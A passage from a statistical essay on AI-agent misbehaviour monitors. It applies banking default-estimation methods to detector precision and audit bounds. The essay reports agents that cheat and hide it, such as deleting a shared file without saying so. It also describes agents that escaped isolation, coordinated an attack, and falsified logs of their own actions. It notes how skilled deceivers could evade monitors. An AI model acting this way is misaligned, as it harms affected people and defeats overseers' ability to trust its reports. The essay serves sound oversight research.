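A detector with 7% precision can still be useful. Reviewers who picked 809 trajectories at random would expect to find less than one case of misbehaviour, compared with 60 among the 809 alarms. But if each alarm shut the agent down, the developers would interrupt about 12 honest trajectories for every misbehaving one.

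### How strong an alarm has to be

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. Dividing the precision by one minus the precision gives

odds that an alarm is right = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The last factor is the alarm's likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often misbehaving units raise an alarm than honest ones do. To reach a precision of P, the likelihood ratio must be at least

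[P / (1 − P)] × [(1 − π) / π]

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies this requirement to the tools that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve between 2 and 6. Misbehaviour by AI agents may be much rarer than that, which raises the requirement further:

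| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 | 171 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 0.01% | 1,111 | 9,999 | 89,991 |

With an FPR of 0.75%, the invented detector has a likelihood ratio of 80. To raise that ratio to 999 without catching more misbehaviour, the detector would need an FPR of 0.06%. Certifying that FPR with the method described earlier would take 4,987 independent honest trajectories, none scoring above the threshold.

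Recalibrating the scores doesn't help. It replaces each score with a better estimate of the probability but normally keeps the scores in the same order. Pollanen proves that when the order is kept, the same units lie above the corresponding threshold, so the TPR, the FPR and their ratio stay the same.

A second check can raise precision by adding new evidence. If its errors are independent of the detector's among both misbehaving and honest trajectories, the two likelihood ratios multiply. A second check with a ratio of 20 would then raise the combined ratio to 1,600 and the precision to 62%. The gain is likely to be smaller if both monitors read the same transcript, because they will often wrongly flag the same honest trajectories.

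Pollanen chose 50% as a benchmark by analogy with the legal standard "more likely than not", because a false alarm there can lead to someone losing their freedom. An alarm that takes a reviewer ten minutes to check doesn't have to meet that standard.

### Precision in published tests

Detectors with good AUROCs run into this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies agents that obey instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. It audits eleven earlier evaluations of detectors for such agents and finds that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None varied that share.

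They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent runs, and calculated their precision at an attack rate of 2%. They set the thresholds of the trained detectors to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. Meta's monitor AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge each action, used its own decision rule.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% |
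|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools called and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The first detector raises 12.2 false alarms for each true one. Its likelihood ratio is about 4, but it would need a ratio of 49 to reach 50% precision. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

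The word-frequency detector is only an apparent exception, because it relied mostly on artefacts of how the benchmark was made. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training runs and only 5% of the attacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the detector to recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.52 and it raised no alarms.

Precision also depends on which negatives are in the test. The first detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% against ordinary benign runs alone, 3.9% against hard negatives alone, and 7.6% against the benchmark's mixture (27% hard negatives). A developer who reports precision therefore needs to state both the base rate and which negatives were used.

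The mix of negatives can also differ between groups of users. Pollanen shows, in a simplified model, that a risk tool is less precise for people whom the police watch more closely, even if they offend at the same rate, because the innocent among them have more recorded risk factors. Similarly, an agent that works for security testers may produce many honest trajectories that look suspicious. The detector's precision for that agent would then be lower than its overall precision.

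Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for silent failures, in which an agent leaves a customer-service task unfinished without any error message. Their detector measures how far a run's activations lie from those of successful runs, with an AUROC of 0.787. At an FPR of 10%, they report a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. Both figures imply a TPR of about 63%. In their test data, where 596 of 660 runs were failures, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 0.98. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review and not replace it.

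### When misbehaviour is common

Base rates aren't always tiny. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests of leading models. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

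OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If the invented detector had a likelihood ratio of 80 for all three, its precision would be 39%, 87% and 99%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, misses would be a bigger problem than false alarms, because a run the detector didn't flag would still have a 40% chance of containing cheating.

These rates come from chosen scenarios with equal weight, so the rates on a company's own tasks could be quite different. Tests of this kind can also miss cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to label cheating in its evaluations, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some instances. But the differences between models are large enough that a developer who switches an agent to a new model can't assume that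 the old base rate, or the old precision, still applies. (Estimating a base rate from few or no observed cases requires methods of its own.)

### A probability for each score

Precision is an average over all alarms, although a trajectory far above the threshold is usually more suspicious than one just above it. To get the probability for a particular score s, we replace the TPR and FPR with f₁(s) and f₀(s), the densities of that score among misbehaving and honest units:

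probability of misbehaviour at s = π × f₁(s) / [π × f₁(s) + (1 − π) × f₀(s)]

A bank's sample with known outcomes often has a different default rate from its current portfolio. Tasche deals with this in two steps. The bank first uses the sample, which need not contain a representative share of defaulters, to estimate a "raw" probability of default for each score. It then rescales the raw probabilities to the default rate it now expects.

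The rescaling follows from Bayes' formula. The odds at a given score are the base-rate odds multiplied by f₁(s)/f₀(s). If that ratio stays the same, only the base-rate odds have to be exchanged. On a logarithmic scale, this adds the same constant to every unit's log-odds:

new log-odds = raw log-odds + log[π / (1 − π)] − log[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the base rate in the sample and π is the target base rate. Suppose a curve fitted to the invented test set gives a trajectory a raw probability of 90%.

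1. In the test set, the base-rate odds are 20/400, or 1/20, and the log-odds are −2.996.
2. In deployment, the odds are 1/999 and the log-odds are −6.907.
3. The shift is −6.907 + 2.996 = −3.911, which divides all odds by about 50.
4. The trajectory's raw odds are 9, so its log-odds are 2.197. After the shift they are −1.714.
5. Converting back gives odds of 0.18 and a probability of 15%.

In the same way, a raw probability of 50% becomes 2.0% and a raw probability of 99% becomes 66%. The developer must set p to the base rate of the data that produced the raw probabilities. Many classifiers are trained on equal numbers of good and bad examples, in which case p is 50% and a raw probability of 99% becomes only 9% in deployment.

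Tasche objects that multiplying every probability by the same factor to correct the average has no theoretical basis and can produce probabilities above 100% when the base rate rises. A less obvious problem when the base rate falls is that no probability can exceed the factor itself. For the invented detector, the factor would be 0.1%/4.8%, or 0.021, so no trajectory could have a probability above 2.1%, however damning its score.

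Even after a correct shift, the average probability over the current portfolio usually differs somewhat from the target. Tasche then adjusts the shift until the two agree, and there is always exactly one shift that works. Developers should note the size of this adjustment. A small one may be due to chance, but a large one suggests that the assumed base rate is wrong or that the scores now behave differently.

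### What has to stay the same

The rescaling assumes that misbehaving units and honest units each have the same distribution of scores in deployment as in the sample. Only the proportions of the two classes may change. Tasche considers this assumption reasonable for a bank if the sample isn't too old.

This assumption is stronger for AI agents, because their tools and tasks can change quickly. Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from their first detector to imitate an agent whose tools the detector had never seen. At the same threshold, the detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Probabilities based on the old distribution would have been far too high for many harmless runs.

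Whether to rescale also depends on why the base rate changed. In earlier work, Tasche distinguished two ways a recession can affect a rating system. Either each score comes to mean a higher risk, or each score keeps its meaning and more borrowers have bad scores. Rescaling is right only in the first case. Suppose an agent misbehaves more often because users now give it more tasks of a risky kind that already got high scores. The probability of misbehaviour at each score hasn't changed, so raising it would count the increase twice.

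### Reading probabilities from a curve

The probability at a score can also be read from the slope of the ROC curve. If a developer lowers the threshold slightly, the TPR and FPR both rise a little, and the slope is the first increase divided by the second. That is the likelihood ratio of the newly flagged units, so

probability at the threshold = π × slope / (π × slope + 1 − π)

For the cumulative accuracy profile (CAP), the probability is π × slope, because the horizontal axis counts all flagged units. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the slope can't exceed 1/π.

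The slope is more informative than the precision for deciding whether to move the threshold. In the invented case where seven of the eight misses score just below the highest honest trajectory, lowering the threshold to the 13th-highest honest score adds 35 percentage points to the TPR and about 3 to the FPR, a slope of 11.7. The newly flagged trajectories have an average probability of being deceptive of 1.2%, while the precision of all alarms is 2.8%.

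A curve drawn from 20 positives is a staircase whose slope is either zero or infinite at every point, so a developer has to fit a smooth curve first. In 2008, van der Burgt proposed a CAP with a single parameter, κ, for portfolios with few defaults:

TPR = (1 − e^(−κu)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

Here u is the share of all units that raise an alarm. A κ close to zero gives the diagonal of a useless score, and a larger κ gives a more sharply bent curve. Multiplying the slope by the base rate gives the probability, π × κ × e^(−κu) / (1 − e^(−κ)). The parameter can be chosen to match the accuracy ratio:

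AR = [2 / (1 − π)] × [1 / (1 − e^(−κ)) − 1/κ − ½]

The invented test set has an AR of 0.90, which gives a κ of 14. The highest-scoring trajectory then has a raw probability of 67%, or 3.8% after rescaling to the deployment base rate. This is probably much too low, because the fitted curve predicts 6.6 misbehaving trajectories among the 12 highest-scoring ones in the test set, and all 12 were misbehaving. With only one parameter, the curve can't match both the overall AR and the detector's performance at the top.

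Because a CAP's shape changes with the base rate, the result also depends on when the developers apply that rate. If they set π to 0.1% from the start, κ would be 19.8 and the highest probability would be 2.0% instead of 3.8%. Tasche therefore prefers to fit the ROC curve, which keeps the estimate of discrimination separate from the base rate.

The usual alternative is the logit curve, in which the log-odds of default rise in a straight line with the riskiness of the score. It is exactly right if the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread. Tasche also describes a "robust" version that needs only the ranks of the scores. It replaces each score with its position among the negatives, converted to a normal scale. The slope of the ROC curve at a given FPR is then

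slope = exp(−a × Φ⁻¹(FPR) − a²/2), where a = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

For an AUROC of 0.95, a is 2.33. A score that only 0.1% of honest trajectories exceed then has a likelihood ratio of 88. At a base rate of 0.1%, a trajectory with that score has an 8.1% probability of being deceptive.

### How large the errors can be

All these curves depend on the measured AUROC, so an error in the AUROC distorts the probabilities. Tasche suggests recalculating the curve for different values within the AUROC's confidence interval. For the invented detector, the logit interval based on the planning formula ran from 0.823 to 0.987. The robust logit curve then gives these probabilities at a base rate of 0.1%:

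| Share of honest trajectories with a higher score | AUROC 0.823 | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| 0.01% | 5.3% | 28% | 46% |

The most suspicious trajectories could have a probability of 5% or 46%, and the test set isn't enough to determine which. The bottom two rows also depend on the assumed shape of the curve, because 400 honest trajectories are too few to observe the score that only one in 10,000 would exceed.

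Tasche simulated five scenarios 1,000 times each to measure the combined effect of such errors. Each run fitted the curves to 250 surviving borrowers and either 25 or 50 defaulters, rescaled them to a default rate of 2.5%, and compared the resulting PDs with the true ones for 300 new borrowers. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of a PD in percentage points for two of the scenarios, both with normally distributed scores. The first number is the median across runs, and the second is the level that 5% of runs exceeded.

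| Scenario | Defaulters | Logit | Van der Burgt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal spread in both classes | 25 | 0.52 / 1.76 | 0.79 / 1.51 |
| Nearly equal spread in both classes | 50 | 0.44 / 1.28 | 0.68 / 1.26 |
| Defaulters' scores more spread out | 25 | 1.24 / 3.40 | 2.28 / 4.99 |
| Defaulters' scores more spread out | 50 | 1.26 / 3.07 | 2.12 / 4.64 |

These errors are large relative to the average PD of 2.5%, even though Tasche assumed that the bank knew the overall default rate exactly. When the spreads were nearly equal, runs with larger AUROC errors also tended to have larger errors in the logit curve, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 or more. More defaulters reduced the errors in this scenario.

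In the scenario with unequal spreads, doubling the number of defaulters barely changed the median error, because both methods fit curves in which the PD only falls as scores improve. The defaulters' scores were so spread out that they were over-represented at both ends of the scale, so the true PD fell as scores improved and then rose again among the very best.

If some deceptive trajectories had very low scores, either curve would give them the lowest probabilities of deception. The alarm rule would also be flawed, because Tasche shows that flagging everything beyond a single threshold is the best possible rule at every error rate only if the likelihood ratio moves in one direction as the score rises. Tasche proposes this condition as a validation criterion but admits it is hard to verify in practice. With 20 positives, a developer could detect only a gross violation, so it is worth also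 sending reviewers a few low-scoring trajectories.

### Cutting scores into grades

Few borrowers, if any, have exactly the same score on a continuous scale, so a bank can't compare the PD at one score with an observed default rate. According to Tasche, this is why the Basel Committee allows only systems with a finite number of grades under the internal ratings-based approach. Tasche describes two ways to set the boundaries between the grades.

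A bank can set the boundaries between grades by fixing the probability of default (PD) of each grade. It starts with the safest borrowers and extends the first grade until its average PD reaches the chosen value, then does the same for the next grade. The worst grade takes the remaining borrowers, so the bank can't choose its PD. Alternatively, the bank can fix the share of all good borrowers that falls in each grade, which avoids mass downgrades in a recession. In both cases, the bank has to update the boundaries from time to time.

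For a detector, fixed probabilities suit a team that ties each grade to an action, such as reviewing everything above a 1% probability. But the score boundaries move whenever the base rate changes, and they are only as accurate as the fitted curve. Fixed shares of honest trajectories are easier to implement because developers can set the boundaries using only the scores of honest trajectories. They also keep the workload stable as long as misbehaviour is rare, since nearly all trajectories in most grades are honest.

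The table applies the second approach to the invented detector, with grade boundaries at the highest and 13th-highest honest scores. It again assumes that seven of the eight misses score just below the highest-scoring honest trajectory, and it uses the expected number of honest trajectories in each grade.

| Grade | Misbehaving in the test set | Misbehaving per month | Honest per month | Probability |
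|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: above the highest honest score | 12 | 60 | 249 | 19% |
| Middle: down to the 13th-highest | 7 | 35 | 2,990 | 1.2% |
| Low: all others | 1 | 5 | 96,661 | 0.005% |

If the base rate were 0.01%, the three probabilities would fall to about 2.3%, 0.12% and 0.0005%. The low grade's probability is especially uncertain because it depends on a single misbehaving trajectory out of 20. The exact 95% interval for that proportion is 0.1% to 25%, so the low grade might contain as many as 25 of the 100 misbehaving trajectories each month.

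More grades would make these estimates worse. With seven grades, the minimum for a bank, each would contain on average fewer than three of the 20 misbehaving trajectories. In one of Tasche's simulated samples, with 17 grades and 25 defaulters, five grades contained no borrowers, and the PDs for the three riskiest grades were guesses based on the shape of the curve. Twenty misbehaving trajectories are enough for about two or three grades, and each grade should contain enough trajectories for the developers to check its predicted rate against audited outcomes later.

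## Bounding the rate of misbehaviour when few or no cases have been seen

The precision of the invented detector depended heavily on a base rate of 0.1%, which its developers had assumed. They could test that assumption with an audit, in which reviewers check a random sample of trajectories in full, whether or not the detector raised an alarm. If misbehaviour is rare, the audit may well find none even though the rate is above zero. For example, an agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 trajectories has a 74% chance of behaving well in all 300 trajectories of a sample. Banks face the same problem with low-default portfolios, such as loans to governments or other banks, where years can pass without a default.

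### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose reviewers audit n independent trajectories and find no misbehaviour. The audit can't show that the rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates:

1. If the true rate is p, all n trajectories are honest with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. This probability falls as p rises. At confidence level γ, we reject every p for which it is below 1 − γ.
3. The highest rate we can't reject solves (1 − p)^n = 1 − γ, so the upper bound is 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n).

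When an audit of n trajectories finds no misbehaviour, the 95% upper confidence bound on the misbehaviour rate is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The invented detector's alarm threshold was certified with the same bound, so it again takes 2,995 clean trajectories to support a claim that at most 0.1% contain misbehaviour. An audit of that size would have only a 5% chance of finding none if the true rate were exactly 0.1%, and a 74% chance if it were 0.01%.

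Published safety tests are often much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass two common benchmarks without a single failure. The chance is 73% for StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and 59% for AdvBench (520 prompts). If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest test reviewed, the bound is 0.14%.

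A reported rate of 0% means little without the number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that the zero and near-zero results AI developers have published count different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times, and Google's counted a task as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used as n, the number of independent trials, in the formula.

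The bound also covers only the population that the reviewers sampled. Applying an audit's result to deployment is a further step, which *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calls the "transport assumption". This assumption would fail if the model behaved differently when tested.

### Most prudent estimation

A bank needs a PD for each grade, and splitting a small portfolio into grades leaves even fewer borrowers for each estimate. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed a way to share data across grades. Their example has 100 borrowers in the best grade, 400 in the middle one and 300 in the worst, with no defaults. We can treat these borrowers as audited trajectories chosen at random from each of a detector's low, middle and high score bands.

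The method, which they call most prudent estimation, assumes only that the ranking is correct, so that p_low ≤ p_middle ≤ p_high. Each band then gets the highest rate that is consistent with the ranking and the data:

1. **Low band.** Its rate is at its highest when all three rates are equal, so all 800 trajectories count as one group. The 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/800), or 0.37%.
2. **Middle band.** Its rate can be as high as that of the high band, so those two bands form a group of 700. The low band may be safer, so its clean record can't count in the middle band's favour. The bound is 0.43%.
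3. **High band.** No band above it limits its rate, so only its own 300 trajectories count. The bound is 0.99%.

Pooling is safe as long as the ranking is right. If the middle and high bands are riskier than the low band, the probability of a clean audit of all 800 is below (1 − p_low)^800, so the true confidence is at least 95%.

Without the ranking, only the low band's own 100 trajectories would count towards its bound, which would be 2.95% instead of 0.37%. Seven-eighths of the evidence about the low band therefore comes from trajectories in other bands.

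Even the lower figure allows a lot of misbehaviour, because most traffic has low scores. If 97,000 of 100,000 monthly trajectories fall in the low band, a rate of 0.37% would mean about 360 misbehaving trajectories that raise no alarm. To lower that number, the developers should audit more low-scoring trajectories. These audits count towards the low band's bound and also test whether the ranking is right.

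### When the audit finds a few cases

Pluto and Tasche next suppose that two borrowers default in the middle grade and one in the worst. With k positives among n trajectories, the bound is the rate p at which k or fewer positives would have a probability of only 1 − γ:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 1 − γ, summed over i from 0 to k

The groups are the same as before. The group for the low band has three positives among 800 trajectories, the group for the middle band has three among 700, and the group for the high band has one among 300. The 95% upper bounds are 0.97%, 1.10% and 1.57%. The low band's bound has more than doubled, although reviewers found no positives in that band, because the method allows for the possibility that all three bands are equally risky.

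In this example the middle grade's observed default rate (0.5%) is higher than the worst grade's (0.33%), which could easily be chance. Suppose instead that the middle grade had two defaults and the worst had none. At 50% confidence, the bounds would be 0.38% for the middle grade and 0.23% for the worst, which is the wrong order. Pluto and Tasche suggest adding imaginary defaults to the worst grade until the order is restored, provided the bank has made sure its ranking is correct. A detector's ranking is usually in doubt, so such a reversal is a reason to audit more trajectories before adjusting anything.

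### When agents misbehave together

The bounds so far assume independent events. Borrowers aren't independent, because a recession can push many of them into default in the same year. The one-factor model, which also underlies the Basel capital formula, represents this with a single common influence. Borrower i defaults if

√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × ξᵢ ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here S is the common factor, such as the state of the economy, and ξᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both are standard normal and independent of each other. The parameter ρ, called the asset correlation, sets how much of each borrower's fate depends on S. The average default rate is still p, but once S takes a particular value y, every borrower's PD becomes

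G(y) = Φ([Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × y] / √(1 − ρ))

Given y, the defaults are independent, so the probability of seeing none among n borrowers is (1 − G(y))^n. Averaging this over all values of y, weighted by their normal density φ(y), gives the overall probability:

∫ φ(y) × (1 − G(y))^n dy

The upper bound is the p that makes this integral equal to 1 − γ, found numerically. It is higher than before because a clean record could now also mean that the true average rate is high but the bank looked in a good year.

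Pluto and Tasche use a correlation of 12%, the bottom of the 12% to 24% range in the Basel formula for loans to companies. The next table adds results for 24% and 50%, which we calculated with the same formula.

| Correlation | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.99% |
| 12% | 1.31% | 1.45% | 2.78% |
| 24% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15% | 16% | 21% |

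At a correlation of 12%, 800 clean trajectories give about the same bound as 227 independent ones. At 50%, they can't rule out an average misbehaviour rate of one in seven. With perfect correlation, the 800 would count as a single observation, and the bound would be 95%. In the example with three defaults, a 12% correlation raises the bounds to 3.42%, 3.77% and 4.41%.

Real defaults do cluster in this way. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, lists the defaults among borrowers that the rating agency Moody's considered investment grade, its safer category, from 1990 to 2010. There were 54, and 39 of them came in just three years: 2002, 2008 and 2009. From 1992 to 1997 there were none in 11,876 borrower-years. A bank that saw only those six years and assumed independence would have calculated a 95% bound of 0.025%, a quarter of the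 average rate over the whole period. (The six years are picked with hindsight, but a bank can't know whether it is living through such a stretch.)

Copies of one AI model may be far more alike than companies are. They share the same weights, so an unusual situation that leads one copy to misbehave may lead most of them to. In July 2026, for example, many of the agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies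 of a single research model.

If the correlation were 12% and the average rate of misbehaviour 1%, the chance of a state in which 90% of agents misbehave would be less than one in 10²³. Using this correlation, which comes from banking, would have badly underestimated that chance for these agents.

The incident doesn't provide a correlation to use instead, though. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and 700 out of 1,200 is the share among those that found the message board, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. The agents also recruited each other, and the one-factor model doesn't account for one agent persuading another. The effects of shared weights and persuasion are hard to separate here. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages from unfamiliar agents, and suggests that being copies of the same or similar models on similar tasks gave them a shared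 context. Both effects tend to produce long periods without misbehaviour followed by a great deal of it at once.

Banks can reduce the effect of correlation by observing several years. If nobody defaults in five years, the three bounds in Pluto and Tasche's example fall from 1.31%, 1.45% and 2.78% to 0.16%, 0.18% and 0.37%. Pluto and Tasche assume that the economy's state has a correlation of 0.3 from one year to the next, falling almost to zero over four years, so five good years in a row are much harder to attribute to luck than one.

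For a detector, a change in whatever the agents have in common is the equivalent of another year of credit data. Auditing the same model on the same tasks for an extra month may add little information, even if it doubles the number of audited trajectories. The developers would learn more by spreading the same number of audits over different tasks, tools and instructions, and by including periods in which agents could communicate. If the common factor is the model itself, they can vary it only by auditing other models, whose rates of misbehaviour may differ for other reasons.

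### Is the bound too cautious?

Critics have objected that Pluto and Tasche's estimates are too high. With three defaults among 800 borrowers, the overall default rate is 0.375%, yet even the best grade gets a 95% bound of 0.97%. Pluto and Tasche reply that such estimates aren't unreasonable given how little information the bank has. They also recommend moderate confidence levels, since the usual alternative, averaging past default rates, has a comparable chance of underestimating the true probability of default. At 50% confidence, the bounds for the three grades in this example are 0.46%, 0.52% and 0.56%.

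Their other remedy is to scale the three bounds down until the average bound, weighted by the number of borrowers, equals the bound for the whole portfolio. At 95% confidence, this multiplies them by 0.77 and gives 0.74%, 0.84% and 1.22%. These figures are less extreme, but the one for the best grade is no longer a 95% bound. Scaling would also do very little for a detector, where the weights would have to be each band's share of traffic. If about 97% of trajectories are in the low band, the weighted average is already so close to the overall bound that scaling lowers the figures by less than 1%.

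Tasche concedes the related complaint that the method can give counterintuitively similar estimates for different grades. This happens because it uses only the number of borrowers in each grade. In the clean example, the middle band's bound is only 0.05 percentage points above the low band's. Tasche points to alternatives, such as the fitted curves described in the previous section, that spread an overall rate across the grades according to the rating system's measured discrimination. Those methods depend on a reliable AUROC.

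Pluto and Tasche also advise against applying the method to one grade of a portfolio that otherwise has plenty of defaults, because the bank would be mixing cautious upper bounds for some grades with ordinary averages for others. A detector's developers could easily make this mistake, since they may find many positives among the alarms and none in the low band. If they report an average for one band and an upper bound for the other, they should label each figure and not use their ratio to measure how well the detector ranks cases.

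The last objection is that the method is subjective, because the user has to choose a confidence level and one or two correlations, and each choice changes the bound. In the clean, independent example, moving from 50% to 99.9% confidence raises the low band's bound from 0.09% to 0.86%.

### Estimating a rate without a confidence level

Bayesian estimation does not require choosing a confidence level. It starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible rate is before anyone sees data. Bayes' formula combines the prior with the audit results into a posterior distribution, and the estimate is the posterior's average.

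Tasche compares two priors for independent defaults. The neutral prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With k positives among n cases, it gives an estimate of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rate the reviewers would have observed with one extra positive and one extra negative. The conservative prior gives each rate p a weight proportional to 1/(1 − p), which is almost flat for low rates and rises steeply near 100%. Its estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 1), the rate with only the extra positive. For an audit of 800 trajectories that finds no positives, both estimates are about 0.125%.

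Tasche also proves that, under the conservative prior, the default rate has a posterior probability of exactly γ of lying below Pluto and Tasche's bound at confidence level γ. A bank that uses their 95% bound is therefore implicitly using this prior and taking the 95th percentile of the posterior, whereas the Bayesian estimate is the posterior mean.

The following table shows Tasche's results for one default among 1,000 borrowers.

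| Estimate | Independent | 18% correlation | 24% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 50% bound | 0.17% | 0.38% | 0.51% |
| 75% bound | 0.27% | 0.94% | 1.34% |
| 90% bound | 0.39% | 1.94% | 2.91% |
| Bayesian, neutral prior | 0.20% | 1.70% | 2.72% |
| Bayesian, conservative prior | 0.20% | 1.75% | 2.83% |

The Bayesian estimates lie between the 50% and 75% bounds when defaults are independent, and between the 75% and 90% bounds when they are correlated. Tasche considers this an advantage because the estimate becomes more conservative when the data are less informative, without anyone having to decide how conservative it should be.

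Tasche acknowledges that the correlation remains a free choice. A bank can estimate it from yearly default counts, but only if there has been at least one default. Even then the estimate can be unreliable. In an invented series with one default in eight years, the estimated correlation was zero.

The prior is also a choice, and it can matter as much as the confidence level it replaces. After a clean audit of 800 trajectories, the estimate of 0.125% comes entirely from the extra positive the prior adds. When events are correlated, the range of the prior also matters a lot. For one default among 1,000 borrowers at 24% correlation, Tasche's estimate is 2.72% if the prior allows any rate, 2.29% if it stops at 10%, and 0.50% if it stops at 1%. Tasche suggests stopping at 10% because this usually makes little difference. Other researchers have proposed priors based on expert judgement. These could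 use knowledge about similar models but would bring back the subjectivity.

The Bayesian estimate is a reasonable average for a team deciding how many reviewers to hire, but it is too low to use as the upper bound a team needs if it wants to tell others that misbehaviour is rare. When an audit of independent trajectories finds no misbehaviour, the Bayesian average corresponds to an upper bound with a confidence level of only about 63%.

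### If the ranking or the audit is wrong

Most prudent estimation takes the detector's ranking of the three bands as given, and this ranking is what a validator doubts. But the method only requires that no lower band be riskier than a higher one. The bands can have equal rates of misbehaviour, so the bounds hold even for a detector that guesses at random.

This could happen if the agents that deceive most skilfully also look the most innocent. Suppose 2% of trajectories in the low band are deceptive and none in the other two. An audit of 100, 400 and 300 trajectories would still find no deception 13% of the time, and the developers would then report a bound of 0.37% for a band whose true rate is more than five times higher. A high AUROC is only weak evidence against this, because a small group of low-scoring deceptive trajectories hardly affects it. If the developers have any reason to suspect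 such a group, they should use the bound of 2.95% from the low band's own 100 trajectories, or audit about 800 trajectories in that band to reach 0.37%.

Reviewers can also miss misbehaviour. If they recognise only a share s of the positives they examine, they find misbehaviour at a rate of s × p. The original bound applies to that rate, so the bound on p is the original bound divided by s. If reviewers recognise only half of the positives, the three bounds double to 0.75%, 0.85% and 1.99%.

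The developers can estimate s by planting known cases among the trajectories the reviewers see. If the reviewers find 12 of 20, the 95% interval for s runs from 36% to 81%, the same as for the detector's TPR. Dividing by the lower limit makes the bounds 2.8 times as high. The combined claim holds with at least 92.5% confidence, because either the original bound or the lower limit for s could be wrong.

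Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. METR had AI agents search about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident for signs that agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The search found 96 transcripts but missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that had set up the main message board. METR thinks it missed them mainly because the falsification was complex and often ran in the background. If reviewers can't recognise some type of misbehaviour at all, s is zero for that type, and no number of clean audits can bound its rate.

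### Forecasting from near misses

An audit records only whether each trajectory misbehaved, while a rival approach also measures how close the model came to misbehaving. Because a language model can answer the same query differently each time, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer in the test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

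Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. They convert each probability p into the score −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The −log p of the highest-scoring query therefore shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to predict the highest probability among a larger number of queries.

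Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one of one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has reduced −log₁₀ p from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the forecast is 2.67 for 10,000 queries, or a probability of 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000 queries, or 1.7%. The developers would then expect 100,000 queries in deployment to include one that elicits the behaviour in about one of every 60 attempts, even though they had never observed the behaviour.

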